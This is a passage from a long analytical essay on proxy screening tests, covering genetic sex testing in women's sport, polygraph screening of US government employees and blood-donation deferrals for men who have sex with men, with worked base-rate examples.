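The two rulebooks differ on the case in the third row. A woman whose *SRY* gene does not work never grows testes, so she does not benefit from male levels of testosterone. The IOC's exception for "other rare" conditions covers her, but she would be excluded under World Athletics' exception as it is worded.

Supporters of sex-based rules disagree about whether genetic testing misclassifies transgender women who blocked puberty. Handelsman and Bermon list them as false positives because they attribute the male advantage to puberty and consider earlier differences minimal. The IOC considers the test result correct, saying that boys already outperform girls before puberty by more than the usual margin of victory and that no evidence shows early transition removes this advantage.

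Handelsman and Bermon estimate that XY DSDs occur in about 1 in 20,000 people in the general population and are 140 to 200 times more common in elite women's sport, or 0.7% to 1%. Suppose 2,000 elite women take the test and 16 are positive. In this invented split, 4 of the 16 have complete androgen insensitivity and the other 12 respond to testosterone to some degree. All 16 positives are correct if the target trait is having the gene, but 4 are wrong if it is male development, and the exception should restore those 4 athletes' eligibility.

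If the target trait is a large athletic advantage, nobody knows how many of the flags are wrong. Handelsman and Bermon suggest that sport can accept a systematic advantage of up to 3%. If 6 of the 12 had less than that in their own events, 10 of the 16 flags would be wrong, and the exception would correct only 4 of them. A critic could report an error rate of 63% and a defender a rate of zero from the same laboratory results.

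### The sports scientists' case

Handelsman and Bermon argue for excluding most athletes who test positive, starting with the size of the gap between the sexes. Elite men outperform elite women by 10 to 12% in running and swimming and by at least 20% in jumping and throwing. For explosive actions such as punching, the difference can exceed 100%. The difference between gold and silver, or between a medal and fourth place, is usually below 1%. An athlete with even a fifth of the male advantage in running would therefore gain about twice the usual winning margin.

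The performance gap between male and female athletes comes mainly from years of exposure to testosterone, which leaves larger muscles, bones and hearts. A current hormone reading shows little about that history, and lowering testosterone does not undo its effects. The SRY gene never changes, so athletes need to be tested for it only once.

They also reject the argument that banning a woman for a genetic advantage is inconsistent with letting the swimmer Michael Phelps compete with a wingspan of 203 centimetres. Long arms occur in both sexes, they argue, and sport has no category for people with short ones. They say women's events exist to protect competitors from the effects of male development, so allowing that advantage would defeat the purpose of the category, just as letting an adult enter would defeat the purpose of an under-17 race. This seems right if one accepts their account of what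 the category is for.

*Fair and Safe Eligibility Criteria for Women's Sport* (Tucker, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), signed by more than 30 researchers, proposes screening athletes and thoroughly following up the rare cases that need it. This uses the test as a first-stage filter, which suits a test that misses very few people with male development.

The argument is weakest for women with DSDs. The 10 to 12% figure compares typical men with typical women, and the research on suppressing testosterone that Handelsman and Bermon cite mostly concerns transgender women. Neither measures how much partial androgen insensitivity or 5-alpha-reductase deficiency adds to an athlete's performance. The high number of XY women in elite sport suggests an advantage, but the count appears to combine several conditions, including complete androgen insensitivity, in which testosterone cannot explain an advantage.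 Bermon also works for World Athletics, which a few months later adopted the approach he was defending.

The International Commission of Jurists' *Joint Statement from Legal Experts on Genetic Sex Testing in Sport* (2026) objects to federations excluding athletes without showing, through peer-reviewed research, that those athletes have a disproportionate advantage in the discipline concerned. The IOC rejects case-by-case assessment because it wants consistency across sports. Measuring an individual's advantage is also hard in practice, because nobody can observe how fast an athlete would have run with a different body. That difficulty is a reason to use a proxy, but it does not show that the proxy is right for women whose conditions researchers have barely studied.

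The IOC also says that testosterone levels in healthy men and women do not overlap, even among elite athletes. According to an article on the website of the radio station AM 920 The Answer, published measurements from hundreds of elite athletes contradict this. Handelsman and Bermon's ranges support the IOC for healthy people, with men above 7.7 nanomoles per litre and nearly all women below 4.8, even those with polycystic ovary syndrome, which raises testosterone. But within those ranges, an XX woman could have a level well above the 2.5 that World Athletics allows its remaining athletes with DSDs.

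### What the exception repairs

The exception deals with the best-known injustice of the earlier tests. María José Martínez-Patiño, the Spanish hurdler with androgen insensitivity, would still test positive, but the rules would now let her compete if doctors confirmed that she had the complete form. She could also find out sooner, because the IOC advises federations to screen athletes when they enter international competition, well before they travel to a Games. The IOC also says that a physical examination must not be part of the initial decision.

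However, the policy puts the burden of proof on the flagged athlete. She is ineligible until she establishes a diagnosis, even if she cannot get one or does not want one. A woman who tests negative has nothing further to prove. *From policy to practice*, a South African guide for doctors, advises them to have an endocrinologist, a gynaecologist, a geneticist and a psychologist or social worker ready in case of a positive result. The IOC says an athlete in a country without such specialists can see them abroad. It promises seminars on how to finance testing but names no fund for the diagnosis, and the $100 from World Athletics was for the first test.

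A federation could pay for the assessment, set a deadline for its own doctors, or let the athlete compete until they finish, but the rules require none of these. Defenders can reasonably say that someone has to hold the evidence and that only the athlete can consent to the examinations. That explains why she must take part, but it doesn't rule out any of these measures. If an athlete disputes the laboratory result, World Athletics tells her to contact the test's provider, take another test or consult its medical manager. She can appeal to CAS only to challenge the rules themselves or how officials apply them.

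Many women flagged in the past preferred to "retire", and an athlete today who fears an investigation can also leave quietly. Nobody will then learn whether she qualified for the exception. The confidentiality that protects her also makes it hard for outsiders to count wrong exclusions, as it did before 1999.

The test is also spreading to people for whom the evidence is much weaker. Outlook India's *What Is The SRY Gene Test* reports that the Athletics Federation of India wants to require it from 2027 in all approved competitions and age groups, once it has completed the legal formalities. Handelsman and Bermon themselves say that junior and recreational sport does not need such restrictions. The base rate is also far lower in these groups. If 1 girl in 20,000 has an XY DSD and the laboratory wrongly reports the gene in 1 sample in 10,000, testing 20,000 girls would produce about one correct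 positive and two false ones. The laboratory's error rate is invented, and the calculation leaves out transgender girls. Among the 2,000 elite women in the earlier example, the same laboratory would most likely produce no false positives. A second test would clear most of the girls who tested positive, but only after they and their parents had learned of the first result.

### Appeals, courts and national law

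The 2019 ruling helps federations because it allows a discriminatory rule that is necessary and proportionate. But that ruling concerned certain events and women who could stay eligible by taking medication. The new rules cover every women's event at the Olympics, unless a sport gets an exemption, and most flagged athletes can do nothing to qualify. Federations may therefore find it harder to prove that the new rules are proportionate.

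The IOC says that no supranational court has found that defining the women's category by sex unjustifiably breaches human rights. In the joint statement, lawyers argue that the tests violate the rights to private life and non-discrimination under the European Convention on Human Rights, and that federations must prove otherwise. In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held that the Swiss courts had not reviewed Semenya's case rigorously enough, but it did not decide whether the testosterone limits were discriminatory.

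French law is a more immediate obstacle. HeadTopics' *CIO et France* explains that the Civil Code allows genetic examinations only for medical purposes or scientific research, with an exemption for anti-doping. The IOC says athletes from France and Norway, where the tests are illegal, can lawfully take them abroad. That may allow French athletes to compete in Los Angeles, but France will host the 2030 Winter Games, and in November 2026 Ferrari was asking what would happen then. She called the tests "extreme violence" against women and was lobbying other European governments to oppose them.

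The two boxers from Paris have fared differently under World Boxing, which in August 2025 introduced mandatory sex testing for its own events. Lin had faced years of public suspicion about her eligibility. Her national federation appealed on her behalf, and The Sports Examiner's *World Boxing approves Paris Olympic champ Lin for competition in female category* reports that World Boxing cleared her in time for the Asian championships in March 2026.

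Khelif asked the Court of Arbitration for Sport to overturn a decision barring her from World Boxing's events until she took a genetic test, according to the court's *Imane Khelif appeals against World Boxing* (2025). In February 2026 she said she would take a test only if the IOC conducted it, but the IOC leaves screening to the federations. By late November she had not fought an official bout since the Paris Olympics, according to 24 Chasa's *Скандалната Имане Хелиф се завръща на ринга*. Her professional debut was due on 15 December, but her Dutch opponent, Clarida Sarabia, had withdrawn and the promoter was looking for a replacement. The promoter gave administrative reasons for the withdrawal, while Kommersant's *Первый профессиональный бой боксерши Иман Хелиф оказался под угрозой срыва* (2026) reported that Sarabia pulled out after a request for Khelif's medical documents.

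## Polygraph screening of government employees

A laboratory can tell quite reliably whether an athlete has the *SRY* gene, and the dispute is about what having the gene implies. The polygraph provides much weaker evidence, because the bodily changes it records have many possible causes. Several US agencies still require employees and applicants to take a polygraph test before they may see secret material. The target trait is disloyalty, meaning that a person has spied, sabotaged or leaked, or would do so given the chance.

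### From a racing pulse to a lie

While a person answers yes-or-no questions, a polygraph records their breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance, which changes with sweating. The standard scientific assessment is the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It explains that practitioners assume lying makes people afraid or agitated and that the agitation shows on the chart, rather than claiming that the instrument detects lies directly.

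Some people are agitated throughout the test, so the examiner needs a baseline. In a *comparison question test*, the examiner mixes the questions that matter with others such as "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" Most people have done something like this and would rather not admit it. An innocent person should therefore react more strongly to the theft question than to one about spying, while a spy should do the opposite. If the spying question produces the stronger reaction, the examiner suspects deception and usually questions the person further.

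An honest person may fear not being believed, and that fear affects the body in much the same way as a liar's fear of discovery. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people who belong to stigmatised groups, or whom others think guilty, can react as liars are supposed to. People can also alter the readings on purpose, for instance by tensing muscles, and a trained spy has the best reason to learn how. The Council's committee found no serious effort at construct validation, which means showing that a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

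### Known events and unknown wrongdoing

When police investigate a robbery, the polygraph examiner can ask "Did you rob the bank on Friday?", and everyone in the room knows what would make the answer true. If only the police and the robber know how the robber got in, the examiner can list several ways in and see whether the suspect reacts to the right one.

In screening, the examiner has no specific event to ask about and has to ask something like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" An employee who once said too much to a spouse may not know whether the honest answer is yes. Two people with the same trivial lapse can interpret the question differently and produce quite different charts. Screening job applicants also requires inferring future conduct, such as spying, from past conduct, such as drug use, and the committee found no plausible theory that links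 them.

Doubts about polygraph screening led Congress to sharply restrict its use by private employers in the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, but the act exempted the government.

### What the review of 2003 found

The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, commissioned the review to assess how valid and reliable polygraph examinations are, particularly for screening staff. The committee found 57 studies good enough to use in estimating accuracy, but all of them concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four also included screening-style questions. Most of the relevant research fell below the standard that US science agencies normally require for funding. The only field study directly relevant to screening applicants was flawed.

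The National Research Council thought even these studies overstated the polygraph's accuracy. Laboratory volunteers risk little by lying. In the field, researchers often lacked independent proof of who had lied, and some examiners already knew the evidence in the case. The committee concluded that tests about specific incidents can tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least when examinees have no training in beating them. It judged that accuracy in screening was "almost certainly lower".

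The agencies' own records were not enough to determine how well polygraph screening worked. The agencies had no stable criterion of success, and it was unclear whether a good test was one that found spies or one that drew out admissions of any size. They also did not collect data in a form that allowed anyone to calculate an error rate.

The committee illustrated the consequences with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and considered that generous to the polygraph. The test would give these results at two cutoffs.

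| Cutoff | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Everyone who fails | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch about 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 41 | 8 | 9,951 |

Press accounts sometimes misreport the first row. CBS News' *Not Close Enough For Government Work*, for example, gives 1,606 as the number of non-spies who fail, but that figure includes the eight spies who fail.

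At the suspicious cutoff, about one in 200 employees who fail is a spy. The lenient cutoff classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone would classify 99.9% correctly. The test performs this badly mainly because so few employees are spies. The committee calculated that if half of 10,000 criminal suspects were guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed the same test would be guilty.

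Examiners dispute the accuracy figures. The American Polygraph Association, the largest US professional body for examiners, cites 80 research projects that put accuracy between 80% and 98%, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service briefing for lawmakers. The association concedes that most of these projects studied known events, but sees no reason to expect accuracy to be substantially lower in screening, since the instrument takes the same measurements. However, the vagueness of screening questions seems to be a good reason to expect lower accuracy.

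If the test classified 98% of spies and 98% of loyal employees correctly, about 200 loyal employees would fail along with nearly all ten spies, and an agency could sensibly investigate everyone who failed. At 80%, the agency would have about 2,000 loyal employees to investigate and would miss two spies. The defenders' case therefore depends on the highest accuracy in the range they claim, which has the least support in screening.

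### Spies who pass and officers who do not

The agencies seemed to use lenient cutoffs. The Defense Department reported that 290 of 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, about 3%, produced significant responses or substantive information. After the FBI discovered that its agent Robert Hanssen had spied for years, it tested about 700 staff, and its director said that fewer than 1% of the results remained unresolved. The National Research Council judged that a spy like Hanssen could have taken such a test three times in 15 years and probably would not have been caught until he had done considerable damage.

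Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph examinations while spying for the Soviet Union, as The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ's Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* recounts.

The CIA has also made the opposite error on a large scale, treating loyal officers as possible spies. A commission under the former FBI director William Webster reported in 2002 that the agency had at one point accumulated "several hundred unresolved polygraph cases". The officers were in effect suspended, some for years, and morale suffered badly. Some of these officers may have been disloyal, but the CIA did not have several hundred spies on its staff, so the test must have held back many loyal people.

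O'Neill spent 27 years at the CIA, took about a dozen polygraphs and later oversaw personnel vetting. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026), he says agencies have halted clearances because an applicant reacted to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, even when nobody ever documented any disqualifying behaviour.

### Why agencies keep the polygraph

Agencies and their supporters say the polygraph deters wrongdoing, draws out admissions, adds to other evidence and has no replacement. It would still deter wrongdoing and draw out admissions if its charts were worthless, provided people believed in them. The other two claims depend on the test's accuracy.

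Polygraph screening may deter potential spies from applying for a job, or from starting to spy, if they expect the test to expose them. The National Research Council thought some deterrent effect was likely, but added that any technique would have one if people believed that it caught liars and that the penalty was severe. It also found surprisingly little research on what produces or weakens deterrence. The effect should be weakest on trained foreign agents, who know the test's limits. Screening also deters some honest people, who avoid or leave government jobs because they fear a false result.

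Publishing the polygraph's error rates would help officials use it sensibly, but would also show potential spies how likely they are to pass. The committee was more concerned about officials believing in the test than about spies doubting it. It found a widespread belief in the agencies that anyone who passes is "cleared", and warned that this could lead them to relax other precautions.

The committee heard many accounts of people confessing to serious crimes or security violations during polygraph examinations after background checks had found nothing. Investigators later corroborated many of these confessions, and the committee did not doubt them. But examiners also interrogate people, and try to convince them beforehand that the machine is infallible, sometimes with a rigged demonstration. Some people confess before the examiner records any charts. The committee found no evidence that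 a real polygraph produces more confessions than an inert machine that the examinee believes is real.

Admissions are informative, and an agency can act on them without trusting the polygraph chart. The National Security Agency's adjudicators appeared to do this in 1983, when a congressional research office found that they gave more weight to admissions than to test results. But a tally of admissions can make the programme look better at finding spies than it is. O'Neill says that nervous applicants volunteer minor security lapses, undeclared relationships or decades-old drug use. None of this would disqualify them by itself, but it changes how the agency sees them, and the most candid applicants may look the worst.

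Agencies respond to criticism of the polygraph's error rates by saying that nobody loses a career over a polygraph result alone. The National Research Council agreed that if agencies screen at all, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation. That would make the polygraph a first-stage filter, like a weak screening test in medicine. But doctors can usually follow a weak test with a much more accurate one, and no such second test exists for disloyalty. An investigation may find nothing because there is nothing to find, and someone must then decide when to stop looking.

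The committee found essentially no evidence on whether adding a polygraph improves on background checks and financial records alone, and no serious study of how best to combine the methods.

When the review came out, Frank Horvath, a professor of criminal justice, defended polygraph screening to CBS News by asking what else the government would use to catch a spy. The committee did find that no other lie-detection technique had outperformed the polygraph, but an agency can also improve security without detecting lies. A commission under John Hamre recommended management and technical changes at the weapons laboratories that would make secrets harder to steal and thefts easier to notice. Critics have suggested closer checks of financial and travel records. The lack of a better lie detector is a reason to keep the polygraph only if screening with it does more good than harm, and the committee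 found its accuracy in employee screening "insufficient to justify reliance on its use".

### The risk of being the one who stopped

An official may accept all of this and still be reluctant to end the programme. At the lenient cutoff in the table, eight of the ten spies pass anyway, so abolishing the test would let through only two more. But when investigators later expose any of the ten, people will ask the official who abolished the test whether it would have caught that spy, and nobody will be able to tell. If the official had kept the test and the spy had passed, the official could at least say the agency had followed the usual procedure.

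Wrongly flagged employees threaten an official's career less than a missed spy does. They are scattered, they cannot easily prove their loyalty, and much of what happened to them is confidential. It is hard to show that fear of blame motivated any particular official, but it would help explain why spy scandals led to more testing. The Energy Department began screening after one such scandal, and the FBI expanded its testing after the Hanssen case, though neither scandal had shown that a polygraph would have caught anyone.

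### The Energy Department's partial retreat

Until 1999 the Department of Energy used the polygraph only to investigate specific incidents. Then intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen secrets from its weapons laboratories, and the department began screening about 800 employees. Congress directed it to screen 13,000 people, and expanded the programme again the next year even though Energy Secretary Bill Richardson had said that testing 800 would be enough. After laboratory scientists protested, Congress told the department in 2001 to design a new programme that took the coming review into account.

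The department first responded to the review by continuing to screen employees. In April 2003 Richardson's successor, Spencer Abraham, argued that the department already followed the committee's advice because it used a failed test only to start an investigation. He relied on a recommendation for limiting harm if screening continued, and ignored the committee's conclusion that the test was not accurate enough to justify screening.

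Pete Domenici and Jeff Bingaman, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate's energy committee, objected. They represented New Mexico, where the Los Alamos laboratory is. By September Abraham's deputy, Kyle McSlarrow, was recommending that the number of people to be tested be cut from potentially more than 20,000 to about 4,500. The Congressional Research Service reports that the department's final rule, in 2006, ended general screening "without specific cause", which the department expected to leave between 2,000 and 2,500 people to test.

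The rule's list of causes includes grounds for suspicion, such as signs of an unreported relationship with a foreign power, but also random selection and assignment to work with an agency that requires the test. Random testing is still screening, so the department had shrunk its screening programme and changed the justification for it, but had not quite abandoned it. McSlarrow had defended random tests by citing the committee's view that they probably deter people better than predictable ones. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce Polygraph Testing*, the department rejected calls to end testing altogether.

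The department was unusually vulnerable to the effects of false alarms. Its weapons scientists were hard to replace and qualified to judge the evidence, and the Hamre Commission had reported "severe morale problems" among them. Few other groups of screened employees had as much influence.

### Who screens in 2025 and 2026

Other agencies did not follow. The committee had counted 11 agencies that screened employees. The Pentagon increased its counterintelligence screening in 2008. Its polygraph tests more than doubled in a decade, to 24,206 excluding some categories, according to a Defense Department report analysed by the Federation of American Scientists. In 2014 a government-wide directive allowed agencies to expand their programmes or start new ones (Federation of American Scientists, 2014).

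The FBI still normally requires a polygraph for access to the most sensitive secrets. ProPublica's *Patel waived FBI's polygraph security screening for Bongino* (2025) reports, citing unnamed officials, that the bureau's director exempted his deputy and two other senior appointees from having to pass. The FBI denied that any of them had failed and said the article misrepresented its procedures. The trade publication ClearanceJobs (2025) reports that many Pentagon posts close to the defense secretary or the Joint Chiefs require the test. Contractors often have to take a polygraph for work that uniformed staff can do without taking one, which is odd if the test is essential to protecting the secrets. O'Neill says polygraphs are still central to clearances in many national security agencies.

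The Department of Homeland Security has widened its use of the polygraph. *DHS Secretary Kristi Noem's Anti-Leak Polygraph Directive Disclosed*, published on a website that campaigns against the polygraph, reports that the department had long tested some staff but had no department-wide screening programme until Kristi Noem, then its secretary, issued a directive. The Pentagon also drew up a plan for random tests at its headquarters, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained.

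Much of the recent growth in polygraph use comes from efforts to find people who talk to journalists. The FBI confirmed to NPR (2025) that it had begun using polygraphs for this purpose, and in May 2026 its director reportedly ordered tests for more than two dozen people (Lyn, 2026, *FBI director ordered polygraph tests on over 2 dozen staffers*). In November 2026 a senior Justice Department official threatened the department's political appointees with polygraphs.

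A leak inquiry starts from a known event and a short list of suspects, so it should suit the polygraph better than screening does. In August 2026 investigators tested about 50 members of the military's Joint Staff over reports that the Iran war had depleted US munitions. Swan, Entous and Haberman report in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests* that examiners asked about the munitions story and also whether people had disclosed classified information to the press at all, which is a screening question. If one of the 50 was the leaker and the test performed as well as in the committee's example at the suspicious cutoff, the leaker would probably fail, and so would about eight innocent people. Eight to one is a far better ratio than 200 to one, and investigators could follow up nine people, but a failed test would still be a poor basis for punishing any of them.

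Employees at Homeland Security told Taylor, Hesson and colleagues (*With polygraphs and probes, Trump administration chases even minor leaks*) that managers ordered some polygraph tests merely because they suspected staff might be talking to reporters, and that anyone who refused could lose their job. The department put one public affairs employee on paid leave after an inconclusive result. Another employee resigned when asked to take the test because they feared a false accusation.

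## Blood donation bans on men who have sex with men

In September 1985 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that blood banks indefinitely turn away any man who had had sex with another man, even once, since 1977. Many other countries adopted similar bans. The target trait was an HIV infection that a transfusion could pass on, and the proxy was membership of a group in which HIV was common. The UK replaced this proxy in 2021 and the US in 2023, and both now ask every donor about their own recent behaviour.

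### A reasonable rule in the 1980s

When AIDS appeared in the early 1980s, nobody knew its cause, so no laboratory could test blood for it. Doctors first saw it in men who have sex with men, then in people who had received transfusions or clotting factor, and it was also unusually common among people who injected drugs or sold sex. From 1983 blood centres asked donors about these risk factors and turned away, or *deferred*, those who had them. According to the FDA's *Recommendations for Evaluating Donor Eligibility Using Individual Risk-Based Questions* (2023), this was then the only way to reduce the chance of spreading AIDS through transfusion. Deferral helped considerably, but thousands of patients still caught HIV.

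The FDA approved the first HIV test in 1985, the same year as the ban. The test detected antibodies, which the body takes weeks to produce, so it missed donors who had caught the virus recently. Asking male donors whether they had had sex with men could exclude some of them.

Men who have sex with men were, and still are, at higher average risk of HIV. *HIV risk behavior profiles among men who have sex with men* (Custer, Whitaker and colleagues, 2023) reports that they account for more than 70% of new US HIV diagnoses. FAIR's *Can donor selection policy move from a population-based donor selection policy* (2020), a review for the UK blood services, reports that they made up about half of the UK's 4,453 new diagnoses in 2018, although only about 3% of men identified as gay, bisexual or otherwise not heterosexual.

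Regulators also remembered acting too slowly. Even after scientists had identified the virus, delays in protecting the blood supply led to thousands of preventable infections. Inquiries in France, Japan and the UK criticised policymakers and blood services for inaction, and *Effect of donor exclusion criteria on blood safety and volume of donations* (Mosselmans, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) traces today's precautionary approach to those failures. An official who knew this history would fear infecting one patient more than turning away many donors. There is also a moral case for this caution, since a patient who needs blood can't easily refuse the risk. But the ban also stigmatised a whole group of men, and that became harder to justify as the tests improved.

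### The window period

The *window period* is the time after infection when a donor's blood may infect a patient but the test does not yet detect the virus. *Nucleic acid testing* shortened it by detecting the virus's genetic material instead of antibodies. US blood centres have used this testing for HIV since 1999. Laboratories usually pool samples from several donors, which makes the test less sensitive. For pools of 24 samples, FAIR gives a window period of 9 days for HIV, 4 for hepatitis C and 30 for hepatitis B.

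Blood services use the window to estimate how often an infected donation gets through:

$$\text{risk per donation} \approx \text{new infections per donor per year} \times \frac{\text{window in days}}{365}$$

If 1 donor in 100,000 catches HIV each year and tests cannot detect the virus for the first 9 days after infection, the laboratory will miss an infection in about 1 of every 4 million donations.

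Laboratory tests will almost certainly detect an infection from last year, so asking donors about sex is useful mainly for identifying infections from the past few weeks, which tests can miss. The US ban still covered a man who had last had sex with a man thirty years earlier, in 1985, even though tests would no longer miss an infection from that encounter for being too recent.

Tests occasionally fail, and staff occasionally release a unit they should have destroyed. Defenders of a long ban were left arguing that, because of these errors, it is safer if infected people never donate. But the errors are rare, and Mosselmans and colleagues found that test error rates made little difference to the risks researchers had modelled.

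### Whom the old rules stopped and passed

By then the US ban was stopping men from donating even if they had been faithful to one uninfected male partner for twenty years, while a man who had slept with several new women in the past month could donate as long as none of them was in a listed risk group.

FAIR examined the 15 UK donors who tested positive for a recently acquired HIV or hepatitis infection in 2018 and 2019, when there were 3.7 million donations. Only two were men who reported sex with men. Eight donors reported heterosexual sex, and five of them had broken no donation rule. One had had two new female partners in the previous three months. Another, who had hepatitis B, had a long-term girlfriend who had recently had a new partner. Laboratory tests detected all 15 infections, but would miss those of similar donors in the window period, when an infection is too recent to detect.

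Heterosexual donors vastly outnumbered the others, and the rule had already kept away most sexually active gay men, so this count does not show that heterosexual donors were riskier. Among people who donated in England between 2009 and 2018, FAIR estimated a syphilis rate of 25 per 100,000 for men who had sex with men, compared with 2 for other men and 0.8 for women. Despite this large difference, nearly all donors in the higher-risk group were free of syphilis.

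The rule also relied on donors answering honestly. America's Blood Centers (2023) cites a survey of 3,185 donors in which 2.6% had donated after having sex with another man. In England, 19 men with recent syphilis had donated even though the rule barred them. Such men said, among their reasons, that they felt safe and no different from heterosexuals. Donors may be more willing to ignore a rule they think is unfair. After the UK shortened its deferral, fewer infected donors were found to have broken it.

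### From a lifetime to three months

Australia replaced its permanent ban with a 12-month deferral in 2000, and most of the UK followed in 2011. In the US, federal agencies began planning studies in 2010 of, for example, how well donors understood the questions and how often blood centres released units by mistake. With those results and reassuring data from Australia, the FDA moved to a 12-month deferral in December 2015. Researchers then compared first-time donors before and after the change. ContagionLive's *First-time blood donors* reports 2.62 HIV cases per 100,000 person-years under the indefinite ban and 2.85 afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant.

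Twelve months is still far longer than the window period. England, Scotland and Wales cut the deferral to three months in late 2017. They doubled the longest relevant window, 30 days for hepatitis B, and added another 30 days as a precaution. The FDA made the same change in April 2020, when the pandemic had caused blood shortages.

But the shorter deferral still used sex between men as a proxy for infection risk, so a man in a settled relationship with another man would have to give up sex for three months to donate.

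### Finding better questions

FAIR (For the Assessment of Individualised Risk) set out to replace the ban. According to *Steering group concludes on a safe way for more men*, from NHSBT, the blood service for England, the group brought together the UK blood services, Public Health England, the University of Nottingham and LGBT+ charities. It reviewed research on how people catch blood-borne infections, studied the records of infected donors, and surveyed current donors and the general public. Psychologists at Nottingham also checked which questions people answer reliably.

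The review linked infection to new or multiple partners, recent syphilis or gonorrhoea, and chemsex (taking drugs to enhance sex). Condom use also affects risk, but people's answers about it were the least reliable. Many donors answer questions in a curtained area with little privacy. FAIR estimated that if staff deferred everyone who had new or multiple partners and did not always use condoms, they would lose 4.4% of current donors. Asking about anal sex instead would reduce the loss to 1.4%.

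FAIR therefore recommended asking every donor about new or multiple partners in the past three months. Staff would ask those who said yes whether they had had anal sex, and defer those who had. The government accepted the recommendations in full. Since summer 2021, men who have had the same male partner for at least three months have been able to donate.

The US counterpart was ADVANCE (Assessing Donor Variability and New Concepts in Eligibility), which ran in eight metropolitan areas from December 2020 to November 2022. It recruited sexually active men aged 18 to 39 who had sex with men and wanted to give blood. The 1,566 participants answered questions about their behaviour and gave blood samples, which were tested for HIV and for a drug used in *pre-exposure prophylaxis* (PrEP), medication that prevents HIV infection. Custer and colleagues found that about half the men without HIV were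 taking PrEP. Of the 789 not taking it, 66% had only one partner or no anal sex in the past three months. Using the PrEP and partner questions together, the researchers estimated that about a quarter of participants could donate.

The questions could identify men who reported low-risk behaviour, and there were many of them. But the study could not show whether the questions would identify men with a recent HIV infection, the donors they are meant to stop, because only four participants tested positive and none of those infections was recent. Custer and colleagues acknowledge that the study could not determine whether the new approach reduced HIV risk as effectively as the old deferral did.

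The FDA's evidence on safety came largely from the UK and Canada, which had made the change in 2021 and 2022 and reported no problems. It also had its own surveillance data and knew how well nucleic acid tests performed. In May 2023 it recommended nearly the same questions.

### What made the change possible

The FDA was able to adopt a questionnaire that other countries were already using. Laboratories test every donation, so blood services could compare infection rates before and after each change in the rules, and each cautious change produced evidence for the next. Agencies that screen staff with polygraphs have no comparable way to check the effect of a change.

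Campaigners kept pressing for change and helped to design the replacement. Stonewall, a British LGBT+ charity, told Scene that it was working with the blood service to end the "blanket restriction". Soon after the 2017 change, a UK health minister had also urged the service to look at individual assessment.

The need for blood clearly affected the timing of the FDA's decision in 2020, but it explains the final step less well. FAIR expected 11,600 to 15,100 men who have sex with men to donate in England under the new rules. In its worst case, the same rules would turn away about 13,200 existing donors there, so the blood service might have gained almost no donors. The stronger argument was that the service could treat donors more fairly without making blood less safe.

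### Safety since the change

The US results so far are reassuring. *No Increase in Transfusion-Transmitted HIV or Hepatitis B Following Implementation of IDA* (2024), from the transfusion medicine association AABB, reports that the blood collector Vitalant saw no rise in donations with confirmed signs of HIV or hepatitis B. AABB's *No Change in HIV Prevalence in Blood Collections Following Implementation of IDA* (2025) reports a similar result for four major collectors, comparing the 15 months before the switch with the 15 months after.

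There are also good figures on the earlier move from 12 months to three. *Current advances in 2025* (Saifee, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring of about 60% of the US blood supply, in which the estimated risk of missing an HIV infection in the window period fell from 0.45 to 0.23 per million donations. Relaxing the rule can hardly have caused this fall. A more likely reason is that fewer people were catching HIV, partly because of PrEP, and that decline could hide a small increase in risk from the rule change.

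Missed infections are also too rare for anyone to judge a policy by counting infected patients. FAIR estimated that UK testing would miss one potentially infectious HIV donation every 12 years. If a new rule tripled the risk, testing would miss one every four years, and it might take a decade or more to be confident that the risk had changed. Mosselmans and colleagues consider the evidence from observational studies very uncertain, partly for this reason.

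A review of 14 modelling studies found that the largest increase in HIV risk in the plausible scenarios was 300%, or one extra infected unit in 25 million donations. According to the review, a cautious blood bank might find the percentage intolerable, while society might accept the absolute number. The models may also overestimate the risk. When researchers checked six of the older ones against real donors, all six had predicted more HIV-positive men than were found.

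Some evidence is less favourable to individual assessment. Countries that adopted it have seen higher syphilis rates among donors who are men who have sex with men, and none of the 14 models covered syphilis. FAIR also points to Italy, which adopted individual assessment in 2001 without formally analysing the risk. HIV rates in Italian donors did not rise significantly afterwards, but in 2018 HIV was about nine times as common among first-time donors there as in the UK. Different infection rates in the two populations may explain part of the gap, but asking about behaviour does not guarantee effective screening.

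### Errors that remain

The new questions wrongly flag some careful people. A man who always uses condoms with a new partner must still wait three months, and so must a couple who both tested negative before they first had anal sex. Some of these people could donate under the old rule. In FAIR's worst-case estimate, the largest group of newly deferred donors was women under 35 who already gave blood.

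The FDA defers PrEP users for three months after their last pill because the drugs can make laboratory tests detect an infection later. Injections last longer, so the deferral is two years after the last one. People whose HIV treatment has made the virus undetectable do not transmit it through sex, but the FDA defers them permanently because a transfusion puts a large volume of blood directly into a vein.

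The questions also pass some people they should stop, because donors may lie or may not know what their partners do. Someone who catches hepatitis B from an unfaithful spouse, for example, can truthfully report one long-term partner. When FAIR applied its proposed questions to the 15 infected donors, it found that they would newly defer at most two of those who had complied with the old rules, and only if those donors had had anal sex. Of 53 UK donors with acute syphilis in 2018 and 2019, 26 had reported neither a new partner nor multiple partners.

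Since 2018, Israel has accepted plasma, the liquid part of blood, from men who have sex with men without any deferral. It has frozen the plasma and released it only if the donor tests negative again at least four months later. The second test detects infections that the first missed because they were still in the window period, but only about 30% of the donors return for it. The method also doesn't work for red blood cells in ordinary storage, because they don't keep for four months.

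## Substitute outcomes in drug approval

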